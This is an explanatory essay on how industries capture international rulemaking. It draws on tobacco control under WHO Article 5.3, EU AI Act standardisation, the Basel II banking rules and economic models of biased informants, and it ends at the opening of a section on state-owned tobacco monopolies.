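# Corporate capture of international rulemaking, from tobacco control to AI standards

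## How international rules are written and where companies take part

Corporate capture of rulemaking occurs when an industry acts to turn a rule from a public aim towards its own interest. The risk arises because companies often help write the international rules that will bind them. They send engineers to standards committees, sit beside regulators on councils, pay membership fees to agencies and supply much of the data that governments rely on. Public authorities have taken opposite positions on whether companies should have any part in writing such rules.

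The governments that joined the World Health Organization's tobacco treaty rejected a role for the industry in making health policy, while the European Commission, the EU's executive, defended a role for companies in writing AI standards. The first principle of the governments' 2008 guidelines, which Tobacco Tactics' *Framework Convention on Tobacco Control* reproduces, is that there is a "fundamental and irreconcilable conflict" between the industry's interests and those of public health policy. In February 2026, the Commission replied to an inquiry by the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, into the technical standards that will support the EU's AI Act. It called the role of industry "central" because turning legal requirements into technical specifications takes industry expertise and because private companies are the main users of the standards. It also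 rejected a proposal to make the experts declare that they have no conflict of interest, meaning a private stake that could bias someone's judgement on a public matter, whether or not it does. The Commission argued that such a rule would shut out every company that provides AI systems.

The two answers are compatible in principle. They rest on different factual judgements about whether an industry's interest can ever fit the public aim and whether anyone outside the industry knows enough to write a workable rule. Intermediate arrangements are also possible, such as letting a company advise but not vote, or comment on a draft but not write it.

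The question of corporate capture now extends to frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which build the most capable general-purpose AI models. It would matter a great deal for an international restraint on AI, meaning an agreement between states to limit its development or use, with some way to check compliance. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that in November 2026 the EU was interested in a global AI deal.

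### Four kinds of rule-writing body

The most formal kind of international rule is a treaty with a conference of its parties, the regular meeting of the governments that have joined. The WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control entered into force in February 2005 and had 183 parties as of 2023. A company cannot be a party. The treaty's text is fairly general, and the conference adds detail over the years through guidelines. For example, Tobacco Tactics' *FCTC Regulations on the Need to Protect Public Health Policies* summarises the guidelines on Article 11, which ask parties to consider plain packaging. Companies therefore have reason to lobby long after states have signed, because an industry that lost an argument over the treaty can raise it again when the conference discusses guidelines.

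Some intergovernmental agencies admit companies as members. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for telecommunications, has 193 member states and over 900 other members, including companies, universities and civil society organisations, according to CADE's *International Telecommunication Union*. Global Partners Digital's *International Telecommunication Union* explains that only governments vote at ITU conferences, the highest of which, the Plenipotentiary, meets every four years. Most of the technical work happens in study groups, where company engineers discuss drafts on equal terms with government delegates. According to ITU, a company that joins as a Sector Member may take part in all the activities of one of the agency's sectors, while an Associate may join a single study group.

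A standards body is an organisation, often private, whose committees write technical specifications that laws may later rely on. The best known is the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). Its European counterparts, CEN and CENELEC (which covers electrical technology), are private-law organisations whose members are national standards bodies, one for each country. These members appoint experts, many of them company employees, to a technical committee that drafts the standard. Anyone with an interest may then comment on the draft through a national member during a public enquiry. Finally, the members hold a formal vote and ratify the text. The experts have no vote at this stage, but companies can also work on the national committees that decide how a member will vote.

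The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), which writes common technical guidelines for medicines, goes furthest in placing companies alongside regulators. RAPS's *ICH Adds 14 New Observers* lists its founders as the drug regulators and pharmaceutical trade associations of the EU, the United States and Japan. By November 2025 the council had grown to 25 members and 41 observers, according to RQA's *ICH Assembly Meeting, Singapore* (2025). Its assembly decides by consensus. If consensus fails, only the regulators may vote on a guideline, according to slides from the Pan American Health Organization (PAHO).

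Companies seldom make the final decision under the formal rules. But counting votes understates their influence, because three of these bodies avoid voting where they can. ICH votes only in exceptional cases, ITU study groups usually proceed once they reach broad agreement, and the Commission describes European standardisation as consensus-based. When a committee works by consensus, people who attend every meeting and bring draft text can shape a document that never goes to a contested vote.

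### How a voluntary text gains legal force

Much of what these bodies produce is voluntary. ITU has issued over 4,000 Recommendations, none of them legally binding, but its member states commonly use them when writing national laws and regulations (Global Partners Digital, 2022). A law can also make a standard mandatory by referring to it directly, as the EU's Economic and Social Committee noted in its highlights of a hearing on standardisation (EESC, 2026).

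The EU mostly uses a less direct method. Since 1985, under the New Approach, EU product laws have stated only "essential requirements" and left the technical detail to standards. A harmonised standard is a European standard that a standards body writes at the Commission's request. Once the Commission has published a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal, a product that follows it has a *presumption of conformity*, which means authorities must treat the product as complying with the law unless someone shows otherwise. Article 40 of the AI Act applies this presumption to general-purpose AI models and to high-risk AI systems, which include many of those used in hiring, education and law enforcement. The presumption applies only to the requirements the standard covers, so a provider who follows a standard that covers record-keeping but not accuracy must still prove accuracy by other means.

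A provider can ignore the standard and demonstrate compliance in its own way, but few have reason to, since that means more work and less certainty. In practice, most companies use the standard to find out what the law requires of them.

Public authorities have some power at the start and end of this process. The Commission writes the request, sends officials to the committee as non-voting observers, and assesses the finished text before citing it. After citation, the European Parliament or a member state can object, and the Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the reference. These powers have some effect. For example, the Commission ruled that ISO/IEC 42001, an existing international standard for AI management systems, was unsuitable for the AI Act's quality management requirement, partly because the standard and the Act rest on different concepts of risk. But the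 Commission has little power over the drafting itself. It can refuse a text but cannot redraft it, because by its own account it may not interfere with the technical content of a standard that meets the legal requirements.

The EU's Court of Justice has treated harmonised standards as part of EU law, and in 2024 it found an overriding public interest in their disclosure. The Commission reads this as applying only after a standard is cited in the Official Journal. On that reading, the public has a right to see the finished standard but not the agendas, minutes and draft contributions from when companies were working on it. The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, noted in an April 2026 letter that the Court has not ruled on those papers (*Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*). She closed her inquiry in November without finding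 maladministration, but encouraged the Commission to press the standards bodies for more openness (European Ombudsman, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, 2026).

Consumer groups have a more basic objection to the arrangement. They argue that a standard that sets how much risk is acceptable, or whose errors count, settles a political question as if it were a technical one. *For a standardisation governance act* (2024), by the European consumer organisation BEUC, called for each new law of this type to be checked to ensure that it does not delegate lawmaking to standards bodies. ANEC, which represents consumers inside the standards system, argues more mildly in CEN-CENELEC's *ANEC’s position on the Revision of Regulation (EU) 1025/2012* that standards should follow political decisions and that the Commission should keep final responsibility for their legality.

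When a law depends on a committee, it may also have to wait for that committee. European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the first substantive amendment to the AI Act, cites the late preparation of standards among its reasons, along with delays in setting up national authorities. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed the duties on many high-risk systems, as National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reported. The delay alone is not evidence that any company stalled the work, but a company that wanted to put off a duty would have had a reason to stall it.

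*Article 41* of the AI Act lets the Commission adopt its own "common specifications" as a fallback, and these carry the same presumption of conformity. In February 2026 it had no plans to do so for AI. In October it proposed new rules for the whole standards system, with clearer deadlines and a clearer role for common specifications, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026). The proposal would also let other standards organisations contribute.

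Under the AI Act, a code of practice is a voluntary document that providers of general-purpose AI models can follow to show that they meet their duties. It does not carry the full presumption of compliance that a harmonised standard does. The Commission can give a code "general validity" across the EU through an implementing act, which is a binding decision. A complainant has urged this step for the current code, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Ombudswoman opened inquiry into possible discrepancies*. Flores Moleón (2026) argues in *How Brussels reproduces Silicon Valley technosolutionism* that combining a binding Act with a voluntary code gives technology platforms a growing role as joint stewards of regulation, and warns of capture.

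### Five ways in for a company

A company can take part in this process in five ways: it can sit on a national delegation, sit on the drafting committee, supply evidence, pay for the work, or run the system that checks compliance.

A company employee on a national delegation represents the state, has access to closed meetings and helps form the state's position. The tobacco guidelines, as quoted in Corporate Accountability's *Safeguard public health from Big Tobacco* (2021), advise parties not to nominate anyone who works for the tobacco industry or for a body that furthers its interests. A company barred from delegations might still send a friendly association as an observer, so the conference screens observers too. In a paper for the conference's 2025 session, WHO FCTC officials listed industry funding, a vested interest in the industry and affiliation with it among the grounds for rejecting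 an observer's application.

Companies have more direct influence over wording when they sit on the drafting committee. In ITU and ICH, companies or their trade associations do so under their own names. Outsiders have more difficulty seeing which companies are represented on European standards committees. The online platform of the AI committee, JTC 21, shows which national standards body appointed each expert but not who employs them, which makes it hard to trace a clause back to a company.

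Companies can supply evidence for a rule without having a seat on the body that writes it. The maker of a product usually knows the most about it and holds the test results, so a regulator who lacks that knowledge has to ask. The company's choice of what to measure then limits what the rule can sensibly contain. As one safeguard, the tobacco guidelines recommend that governments require the industry's information to be transparent and accurate. Another is for public bodies to build their own knowledge. In February 2025 about a dozen officials from the Commission and its research centre reviewed all the draft AI standards themselves, and found problems with their scope, their level of detail and how they fitted together.

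Participants in standards work have to pay fees and cover staff time and travel. At ITU the unit of contribution for Sector Members was 63,600 Swiss francs in 2019–2023, according to ITU's *Terms & Conditions*. The usual minimum for the standardisation sector was half a unit, or 31,800 francs, and members could choose to pay up to 40 units, or about 2.5 million. The minimum is trivial for a large telecom company. For civil society organisations such fees are "very high – if not prohibitive", according to ECNL (2025), a centre that works on non-profit law. The EU tries to correct the imbalance with grants. On average it gives €1.37 million a year to ANEC, €833,000 to an environmental coalition, €366,000 to the European trade unions' confederation and €1.65 million to a body for small businesses. These grants cover all their work on standards, not just AI. The Commission concedes that the length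 of the process and the cost of taking part are still among these groups' main difficulties.

Finally, companies can take part after the rule is finished, when someone has to test the product, audit the company or run the database. A company may do this work itself, sell the technology for it or pay the firm that does it. Standards also matter at this stage. Under *Article 32* of the AI Act, an inspection body that meets the relevant harmonised standards is itself presumed fit to inspect. In JTC 21, a single working group handles the drafts on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment, so the same experts can work on both what providers must do and how assessors will judge it.

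For an international restraint on AI, this stage could matter more than the negotiation. States might agree on a limit in one sentence and then need years to settle how to measure it. If the companies subject to the limit supplied the measuring tools, or controlled the access that inspectors needed, they could loosen the limit in practice without any change to the treaty's text.

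## What capture means and how it can be shown

Minutes and membership lists can show that a company took part in writing a rule, but they seldom show what the rule would have been without the company's involvement. Definitions of capture differ mainly in how much a critic must prove about how the company changed the rule.

### From Stigler to a standard of proof

The economic theory of capture owes most to George Stigler of the University of Chicago, who argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that regulation is, as a rule, "acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit". An industry might want four things from the state: subsidies, barriers to new competitors, measures against substitute products, and help in fixing prices. Stigler expected most industries to prefer entry barriers over cash subsidies, because new entrants would take a share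 of the subsidies. Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that Stigler's article never uses the phrase "regulatory capture". A retrospective published on ProMarket lists five weaknesses in the article, the first of which is that "as a rule" is an overstatement.

Stigler tested the theory on state limits on the size and weight of trucks. By the early 1930s every American state had such limits, and the railways, which were losing freight to trucks, had reason to want them tight. Stigler predicted looser limits where farmers owned many trucks, where the roads were good, and where the railways mostly carried goods over long distances, because trucks competed less well on long hauls. Figures for 48 states fitted all three predictions. The railways' influence was plain in Texas and Louisiana, where a truck serving one railway station could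 carry 14,000 pounds, but a truck serving two or more, which competed with the trains, could carry only 7,000.

In other cases, the evidence was that rules matched an industry's interests, which can happen without capture. *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014) faults the research that followed Stigler mainly for relying on such evidence. One of its examples is the US limit on cotton dust in workplaces. Once the large firms had paid to comply, they stopped asking for changes, and the economist Kip Viscusi inferred that they valued the rule as a barrier to newcomers. Carpenter and Moss reply that inertia, the many obstacles to changing American law, or broad public support could explain the rule's stability just as well. They also cite the economist Roger Noll's warning that because every regulation redistributes income, a search for winners is "virtually certain to succeed".

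*Regulatory Capture* (Dal Bó, 2006) reviews the theory and evidence on how influence works, including through staff moving between regulators and firms, selective information, and threats. Later authors have taken different definitions from this review. *Regulation and Regulatory Capture* cites it for the idea that regulated firms manipulate the authorities that supervise them. *Regulation and NLP (RegNLP)* (Goanta, Aletras and colleagues, 2023) cites it for the wider idea that regulation shifts from the public interest towards "specific groups", and warns that prominent academics as well as companies could capture AI regulation. The wider definition covers more cases but does not specify who causes the shift.

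Carpenter and Moss define regulation as captured when the industry's own intent and action move it "consistently or repeatedly" away from the public interest and towards the industry's. To show capture, a critic must describe the public interest in terms that could be proved wrong, and then show that policy shifted away from it towards the industry's interest. The critic must also show that the industry deliberately pursued the shift and did enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

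Few cases meet this standard. Carpenter and Moss think the best American candidate is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which, according to Stigler, had not let in any new trunk airlines since its creation in 1938. Even there, they say the industry's causal role is hard to prove. They accept that their standard will miss some real cases because they think false diagnoses are far more common.

They also treat capture as a matter of degree. Under *weak capture*, the industry's influence reduces a rule's benefits, but the public is still better off with the rule than with none. Under *strong capture*, the public would be better off if the rule were scrapped or completely replaced. In the closing chapter of the same book, Moss and Carpenter conclude that compelling evidence no longer supports the older, more extreme diagnoses.

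The distinction affects the remedy, because writers who expect capture often recommend less regulation. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson 2026), for example, draws on Stigler to argue that existing general law should govern AI with few new statutes, partly because the large technology companies would shape any new ones. But companies can also profit by making a rule, or its enforcement, less strict than the public interest requires, which Carpenter and Moss call *corrosive capture*. Abolishing a rule weakened in this way would help the industry further by removing the restrictions that remain. Carpenter and Moss note that much of the recent debate about capture concerns cases of this kind.

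The scholars Walter Mattli and Ngaire Woods (2009) say that global regulation is in the public interest if everyone likely to be affected had a voice in forming it. *Why Basel II Failed and Why Any Basel III is Doomed* (Lall 2009) quotes this definition. Mattli and Woods expect capture where rule-writers meet in closed and secretive forums, but they do not think open forums are enough to prevent it. They think the people harmed by a bad rule must also know how it harms them, have the backing of someone with money and expertise, and agree on what they want instead. These conditions help predict where capture is likely, but defining the public interest by procedure counts against every rule from a closed committee, even one that protects the public well.

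### Four tests, and what falls short of them

For an international rule, these ideas lead to four tests:

1. Access: did the companies have access that others lacked? Membership lists, minutes and records of meetings can answer this.
2. Movement: did the text move their way? A critic can compare successive drafts with what the companies asked for.
3. Cause: did their action bring the change about? The order of events helps, as do officials' own accounts of their reasons, but a critic also has to consider what else could have produced the same text.
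4. Harm: did the public aim suffer? This requires a statement of the aim, preferably one that predates the dispute.

Companies' access to rulemakers is usually the easiest thing to establish and the weakest evidence of capture. Carpenter and Moss do not require it, since a company can also shape a rule in its favor from outside, for example by threatening to sue. Access is still worth checking in international bodies, where much of the work happens in closed committees and unequal access may be the first sign of capture.

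Harm is hard to establish because people disagree about what the public interest is. Carpenter, writing on ProMarket, suggests defining it by the aims lawmakers wrote into statutes. An international body's published objectives can serve the same purpose, although an industry may have influenced those too.

Several things that people call capture pass only some of these tests. Lobbying is an attempt to influence a rule, and it can fail. Even when lobbyists get the result they wanted, the regulator may have wanted it anyway. Commain's doctoral thesis (2022) treats measuring success and tracing influence as separate problems. Participation can improve a rule, as when a company's engineer points out that a proposed test does not work. A conflict of interest can justify precautions without showing that anything went wrong.

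A shared outlook is harder to classify. Regulators who deal with one industry for years may adopt its assumptions and vocabulary without noticing, which James Kwak, a contributor to Carpenter and Moss's book, calls *cultural capture*. The US Social Science Research Council notes that culture is hard to measure as a simple variable. Under Carpenter and Moss's usual standard, a change in the intellectual climate counts as capture only if it harms the public and companies deliberately worked to bring it about. An official who came to favour light rules by reading economics textbooks is therefore not captured, though the resulting rules may be just as bad.

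### The dispute over the Basel Committee

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, where central banks and supervisors agree common rules for international banks, is a good case for the tests because researchers have studied the same negotiations and disagreed. The committee's main rules set how much capital a bank must hold. Capital is mostly shareholders' money, which can absorb losses. The first accord, in 1988, required capital worth 8% of a bank's assets, with each asset weighted by a crude measure of its risk. Banks generally prefer to hold less, because shareholders' money costs them more than borrowed money. In 1999 the committee said it wanted a replacement that would at least maintain the overall level of capital in the system, make competition between banks more equal, and cover risks more comprehensively. It published the new accord, Basel II, in 2004.

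In *From failure to failure*, Lall (2012) argues that large international banks captured the Basel Committee's rulemaking for Basel II. Lall used committee documents, press releases and interviews to trace how particular provisions changed. The most important provision let the largest banks estimate credit risk with their own models. The Institute of International Finance (IIF), a lobby for large banks with close personal links to the committee's leaders, began pressing for this in November 1997. Regulators were sceptical at first, and in 1998 Bank of England economists reported "significant hurdles". By mid-2000, after intense lobbying, every member of the committee had accepted the idea. Small banks and developing countries objected to the detailed draft of 2001, too late to change it.

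Official impact studies then found that the accord would miss its aims. In the United States, minimum capital would fall by an average of 15.5% for banks using their own models. An international study found that it would fall by up to 26.7% for such banks and rise by 1.7% for banks using the standard method.

Lall found a similar pattern in other provisions. The 1999 draft gave the safest-rated slices of securitised loans a risk weight of 20%. After the industry complained, the committee cut the weight in stages to 7% for banks using their own models. In 2001 it dropped a proposed charge for the risks of credit derivatives, which the derivatives industry's association had opposed. A former committee member admitted that the industry had "convinced" regulators that these instruments needed less capital.

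Lall's explanation is timing. The IIF learned of the committee's plans early through personal contacts, and by the time others got involved, regulators and banks had invested too much in the draft to start again. On this account, getting involved early matters most when no legislature seriously examines the rules, as with highly technical ones.

Young (2012), in *Transnational regulatory capture?*, used archives and interviews with participants in the negotiations and reached a different conclusion. Private lobbyists had unprecedented access to the committee, but this did not always give them influence, and their influence sometimes made rules stricter. An earlier thesis, Young (2010), *Private sector influence and the international political economy of banking regulation*, compared lobbying campaigns at the international level and in Canada, Germany, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United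 States. Conflict between businesses strongly affected whether a campaign succeeded. No single condition was enough to produce influence, and the combination that did was "highly fragile".

A count of proposals gives Young some support. Goldbach (2015) scored nine national and international actors by whether Basel II reflected what each had asked for. Transnational banks won on 17 proposals and lost on 26. The committee won on 28 and lost on 17, and American regulators won on 18 and lost on 18. But the count gives every proposal the same weight, and the large banks may have gained more from the right to use their own models than they lost from all 26 defeats.

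Much of the disagreement between Lall and Young comes from their methods. Lall started with provisions that fell short of the committee's aims and traced their origins. This method can find capture where it happened but provides little evidence of how often lobbying fails. Young started with the lobbying campaigns and examined which ones worked. Both could be right if the large banks won a few very valuable provisions and lost on many others.

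Lall has good evidence that banks had access to the committee, that the committee changed its position on letting banks use their own risk models, and that this change harmed its stated aims. The evidence that the banks caused the change is weaker. Regulators had their own reasons to want a finer measure of risk, since the 1988 accord was crude and banks were already exploiting it. They changed their minds after the lobbying, so the banks probably influenced them, but this does not establish what the committee would otherwise have done.

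*The political economy of financial regulation* uses leaked voting records from Basel II and its successor, Basel III, and finds that a regulator's probability of opposing a proposal rises by 30% if its country's leading bank opposes it. This is evidence of influence but not proof, because a regulator might agree with the bank out of concern for the national economy.

Whether Basel III, which followed the 2008 financial crisis, counts as capture also depends on the baseline. Lall counts it as a second failure because the committee retreated from several of its proposals under pressure from the banks. But Basel III still raised the minimum ratio for the best-quality capital from 2% to 4.5%. It served the public less well than the committee's first proposals would have but better than the old rules did, which makes it at most weak capture in Carpenter and Moss's terms.

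### Relying on a biased informant

During the Basel III talks, the Institute of International Finance (IIF), a banking industry group, estimated that a 2% rise in capital requirements would cut economic output in the eurozone, the United States and Japan by 3.1% by 2015. An official study estimated a loss of 0.38% over five years, about an eighth as much. Regulators could make their own estimate in this case, but often they can't, and they have to decide how much to believe a company that knows more than they do and wants a laxer rule.

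Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel analysed this kind of problem in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982). Their standard example can be adapted to regulation. Suppose the safe level of laxity for a rule lies between 0, the strictest, and 1. The company knows the safe level, but the regulator knows only that every value in the range is equally likely. The regulator wants to set the rule at the safe level, while the company wants it laxer by an amount b. Each side's loss is the square of the distance between the rule and that side's target. The company sends a message that nobody can check and that does not itself affect either side's loss, and the regulator then sets the rule.

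An exact report is not credible. If the regulator believed it, the company would gain by overstating the safe level by b. If the regulator then subtracted b, the company would overstate it by more. But the company can credibly give a vaguer report that indicates which of several ranges contains the safe level, and the regulator can set the rule at the middle of that range.

For this to work, a company whose safe level falls on the boundary between two ranges must be indifferent between the two rules that would follow. This makes each range 4b wider than the one below it. If the first range has width w, then N ranges have a total width of Nw + 2N(N−1)b, which must equal 1. Since w must be positive, the largest number of distinct messages is the largest N for which 2N(N−1)b is below 1.

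With b = 0.05, three messages give 0.6 and four give 1.2, which exceeds 1, so the company can use at most three. The first range is (1 − 0.6)/3, or about 0.13, wide. The second is 0.2 wider, so the next cut is at about 0.47. With b = 0.2, two messages give 0.8, and the single cut is at 0.1. With b = 0.25, two messages give exactly 1, so the first range would have zero width and nothing the company says is informative.

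| Company's bias (b) | Ranges it can credibly distinguish | Rule the regulator sets | Reduction in the regulator's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0–0.13, 0.13–0.47, 0.47–1 | 0.07, 0.30 or 0.73 | 81% |
| 0.2 | 0–0.1, 0.1–1 | 0.05 or 0.55 | 27% |
| 0.25 | None | 0.5 | 0% |

The ranges are narrowest at the strict end. A company that always wants looser limits is believable when it admits that a product needs tight ones, and much less believable when it says that loose ones are safe. In these terms, the tobacco guidelines' claim of an irreconcilable conflict is a claim that b is very large.

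In this model, the company's bias makes the rule less accurate, sometimes too lax and sometimes too strict, but not laxer on average, because the regulator allows for the bias. The company also loses from the inaccuracy. Relying on a biased informant can therefore harm the public aim without any capture. If the regulator instead overlooks the bias and takes the report at face value, perhaps because officials have come to share the industry's outlook, every rule is too lax by b.

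The model also implies that a regulator can do better by letting the company write the rule than by only taking its advice, which is awkward for anyone who wants to keep companies away from the drafting. The company's rule would always be too lax by b, but it would reflect everything the company knows. With b = 0.2, the regulator's expected loss would be 0.04, compared with about 0.06 if the regulator kept control and listened to advice. Wouter Dessein made the general point in *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (2002). Once b exceeds about 0.29, the regulator does better to ignore the company and set the rule at 0.5. An independent source of information would be better than any of these options, since the regulator could then set the rule at the safe level.

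### Ways to get better information

Crawford and Sobel's result depends on the company being free to say anything. Paul Milgrom and Sanford Grossman showed in separate papers in 1981 that if the company can withhold evidence but cannot fake it, and the regulator knows it has the evidence, silence counts against the company. A company with proof that a very lax rule is safe will disclose it. The regulator infers that any company staying silent has weaker evidence, so a company with slightly weaker evidence does better to disclose its evidence too. The same reasoning applies at each step down, until the only company with no reason to disclose is one whose product needs the strictest rule. The argument fails if the regulator cannot tell whether the company ever ran the test. A company that fears a bad result can then avoid running the test, or hide the result and deny having run it.

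A legal duty to disclose all test results solves part of this problem if it covers abandoned tests and outsiders can check the data. But it does not produce new evidence, and it may discourage companies from testing, so regulators may also have to require particular tests.

A regulator can also consult a second expert. *A Model of Expertise* (Vijay Krishna and John Morgan, 2001) considers one who knows as much as the first and speaks after hearing the first one's advice. If both are biased in the same direction, consulting them both is no better than consulting only the less biased one. If they are biased in opposite directions, consulting both always helps, and a further round of rebuttal can sometimes bring out the whole truth. By this logic, ten companies that all want a lax rule may tell a regulator little more than one would. A consumer group, or a rival company that would gain from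 a strict rule, could add much more, but only if it knows the facts. EU grants help consumer and environmental groups take part in standards work, but do not give them the companies' test data.

These models assume that the company knows the safe level exactly, that the regulator knows the size of the company's bias and wants only what the public wants, and that the two sides meet once to set a one-dimensional rule. Real companies can be wrong about their own products. They also deal with the same officials for years, which may give them a reason to protect a reputation for honesty. The models leave out the jobs and threats discussed in Dal Bó's review, and an investigator could not determine b from a committee's minutes. The figures in the table are also the best case for communication, because the model always allows another outcome in which the regulator ignores whatever the company says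 and the company has no reason to say anything useful.

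## Article 5.3: keeping tobacco companies out of tobacco policy

In the model of a biased informant, a regulator does better to ignore a sufficiently biased company. The governments that wrote the WHO tobacco convention reached much the same conclusion from how the companies had behaved.

Much of the evidence came from the companies' own files. In the 1990s, lawsuits in the United States forced the large cigarette makers to release internal documents, and WHO appointed an expert committee to search them for work against the agency. After the committee reported in 2000, the World Health Assembly, the annual meeting of WHO's member states, cited its findings in a resolution. The resolution, which WHO quotes at the start of the guidelines on Article 5.3, concluded that the industry had long acted "with the express intention of subverting the role of governments and of WHO" in tobacco policy.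 *Controlling corporate influence in health policy making* (Fooks, Smith and colleagues, 2017) cites later studies of company documents, which found that the companies had weakened, delayed and prevented health measures over several decades.

Such documents bear on the test of cause, because an internal memo can show what a company was trying to do.

Under Article 5.3, which is a single sentence, governments "shall act to protect" their public health policies on tobacco from the industry's vested interests, commercial or otherwise, in a way that fits their national law. Fooks and colleagues call it the first provision of its kind in an international treaty. The word "shall" makes this a binding duty, but each government decides how to fulfil it, and the article does not ban meetings with tobacco companies.

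### The 2008 guidelines

In 2008 the parties agreed on detailed guidelines based on four principles. The first is that the industry's interests conflict irreconcilably with public health. The second and third are that governments should be accountable and transparent when they deal with the industry, and should require the same of it. The fourth is that the industry should get no incentives to set up or run its business, because its products are lethal.

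Eight main recommendations follow, which the guidelines break down into 34 specific measures.

| Main recommendation | Examples of specific measures |
|---|---|
| 1. Raise awareness of tobacco's harms and of industry interference | Inform all branches of government about the industry's tactics, including front groups |
| 2. Limit contact and make it transparent | Hold meetings in public where possible and disclose the records |
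| 3. Reject partnerships and unenforceable agreements | Refuse laws drafted by the industry, and voluntary codes offered in place of binding rules |
| 4. Avoid conflicts of interest among officials | Keep industry employees off government committees; ban gifts; ban or disclose political donations |
| 5. Require transparent and accurate information from the industry | Make companies report production, revenue, marketing and lobbying, with penalties for false statements |
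| 6. Regulate activities the industry calls socially responsible | Refuse its donations; stop it publicising its charity |
| 7. Give the industry no preferential treatment | Grant no tax exemptions or other privileges |
| 8. Treat state-owned companies like any others | Separate tobacco policy from the management of the company |

The limit on contact is stricter than ordinary lobbying rules, most of which allow any meeting that the official registers. Under the guidelines, governments should deal with the industry "only when and to the extent strictly necessary" to regulate it and its products. An inspector can visit a factory, and a ministry can explain a new labelling rule to the companies that have to print the labels, but a dinner to improve relations would not qualify. The guidelines do not define necessity further, so a ministry that wants a meeting can usually find a reason for one.

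The guidelines are not binding, and governments are "encouraged" to follow them as far as national law allows. Fooks and colleagues report that lawyers agree the guidelines still count in interpreting the treaty, as a later agreement between its parties. They also suggest that adopting every recommendation is arguably the minimum that Article 5.3 requires, which is hard to reconcile with a text that only encourages governments to adopt them.

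### The argument for exclusion

Cigarettes addict and kill people who use them as the maker intends. *Association between Tobacco Industry Interference Index (TIII) and MPOWER measures* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2024) puts deaths from tobacco at more than eight million a year. A carmaker can fit better brakes and sell as many cars as before, but a policy that cuts smoking also cuts cigarette sales. The guidelines therefore treat the conflict between the tobacco industry's interests and public health as irreconcilable.

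Despite this conflict, governments and cigarette makers both lose money when smugglers sell untaxed cigarettes, and companies often offer to help customs officers catch the smugglers. But even here their interests may diverge. The *Global Tobacco Industry Interference Index 2025* (Assunta, 2025) cites findings by tribunals and regulators in several jurisdictions that the industry was complicit in the illicit trade.

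A large conflict of interest is a reason to discount what companies say, but not in itself a reason to refuse to listen. In the model, a regulator loses nothing by listening, because it can always ignore the message. Listening becomes harmful because of the industry's record of deceit. Fooks and colleagues describe company submissions to public consultations that make poor evidence look scientific, which officials can see through only after long, detailed checking. They also argue that regular meetings lead officials to trust a company and become less wary of its information.

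Governments can exclude tobacco companies and still write good rules, because most tobacco policy doesn't require the companies' advice. WHO's standard package of measures, known as MPOWER, covers monitoring tobacco use, creating smoke-free places, helping people quit, warning people of the dangers, banning advertising and raising taxes. Public health researchers can study all of these without a cigarette maker's help. Governments do need some facts that only the companies hold, such as what they spend on marketing, so the guidelines make disclosure compulsory. Companies must supply the data or face penalties, but they have no part in deciding what to do with it. The case for exclusion is weaker for rules about what a cigarette may contain or emit, since these depend on technical test methods.

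### Objections

Advocates of newer nicotine products deny that the conflict is irreconcilable. If e-cigarettes, nicotine pouches and devices that heat tobacco without burning it do less harm than cigarettes, a company could make money and improve public health by moving smokers onto them. Several groups pressed this case around COP11, the eleventh session of the treaty's conference, held in Geneva from 17 to 22 November 2025. *Interference around COP 11 & MOP 4*, published by the industry-monitoring website Tobacco Tactics, lists many of them. Knowledge-Action-Change published a briefing that cited growing evidence that the products are significantly safer than cigarettes. Clearing the Air called for Article 5.3 to be re-evaluated and for leading journals to stop excluding industry-funded research. The World Vapers' Alliance complained that the conference shut out consumers. The website traces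 tobacco money to all three, mostly through intermediaries. This funding is a good reason to check the groups' claims, but it does not make them false.

Lehmann, Schürch and Ruggia (2026) reply in *Technovation and Narrative Power* that the claim of lower long-term risk is contested and lacks sufficient evidence. The case for exclusion does not depend on settling that dispute. A company that sells both cigarettes and substitutes gains when a smoker switches, but also when a smoker uses both or when a teenager who would never have smoked takes up nicotine. Its interests therefore match the public's on only some questions. Independent researchers can test the company's evidence without the company taking part in the drafting.

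The objection is stronger against the breadth of the guidelines. They cover anyone "working to further" the industry's interests, but they provide no way to tell a paid advocate from a scientist or a vaper who happens to agree with the industry. A health ministry that read the phrase broadly could exclude honest critics of its policy.

Another objection is that excluding the industry moves its contact with officials out of public view. SindiTabaco, a Brazilian tobacco industry union, sent people to Geneva for COP11 with a group of Brazilian parliamentarians. They could not enter the sessions, but they met several times with Brazil's permanent representative to the United Nations in Geneva. The union said it was defending people in the sector, even if it had to do so "behind the scenes".

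The guidelines address the risk that excluding tobacco companies will drive meetings into secret by asking governments to disclose any meetings they do hold. Few governments have adopted either the limits on contact or the disclosure rules. Fooks and colleagues found that governments usually adopted the two measures together, and that contact was completely unregulated in most cases, from 59% in the Americas to 89% in Africa. Exclusion cannot explain hidden meetings in countries that never adopted it. In countries that did, the size of its effect on secrecy is unknown because nobody counts unrecorded meetings.

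Tobacco growers complain that the conference decides on their livelihoods without hearing them. An Indian farmers' federation called growers "victims of policy decisions taken without their voice". SindiTabaco said that 138,000 Brazilian farmers had a stake. Excluding growers is a real defect under Mattli and Woods's definition, by which a rule serves the public interest if everyone affected had a voice in it. Growers can still work through their own governments. The Federation of Free Farmers, which represents rural workers in the Philippines, praised the country's delegation at COP11 for taking farmers' circumstances into account. If growers could speak for themselves at the conference, there would also be a question about who represents them, because Tobacco Tactics describes the International Tobacco Growers' Association as a front group that the major cigarette manufacturers set up and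 run.

### When the state owns the company

A government can exclude its tobacco industry from policymaking only if the two are separate. In China, which has more tobacco users than any other country, the state owns the cigarette monopoly, and the same organisation runs it and regulates the trade.

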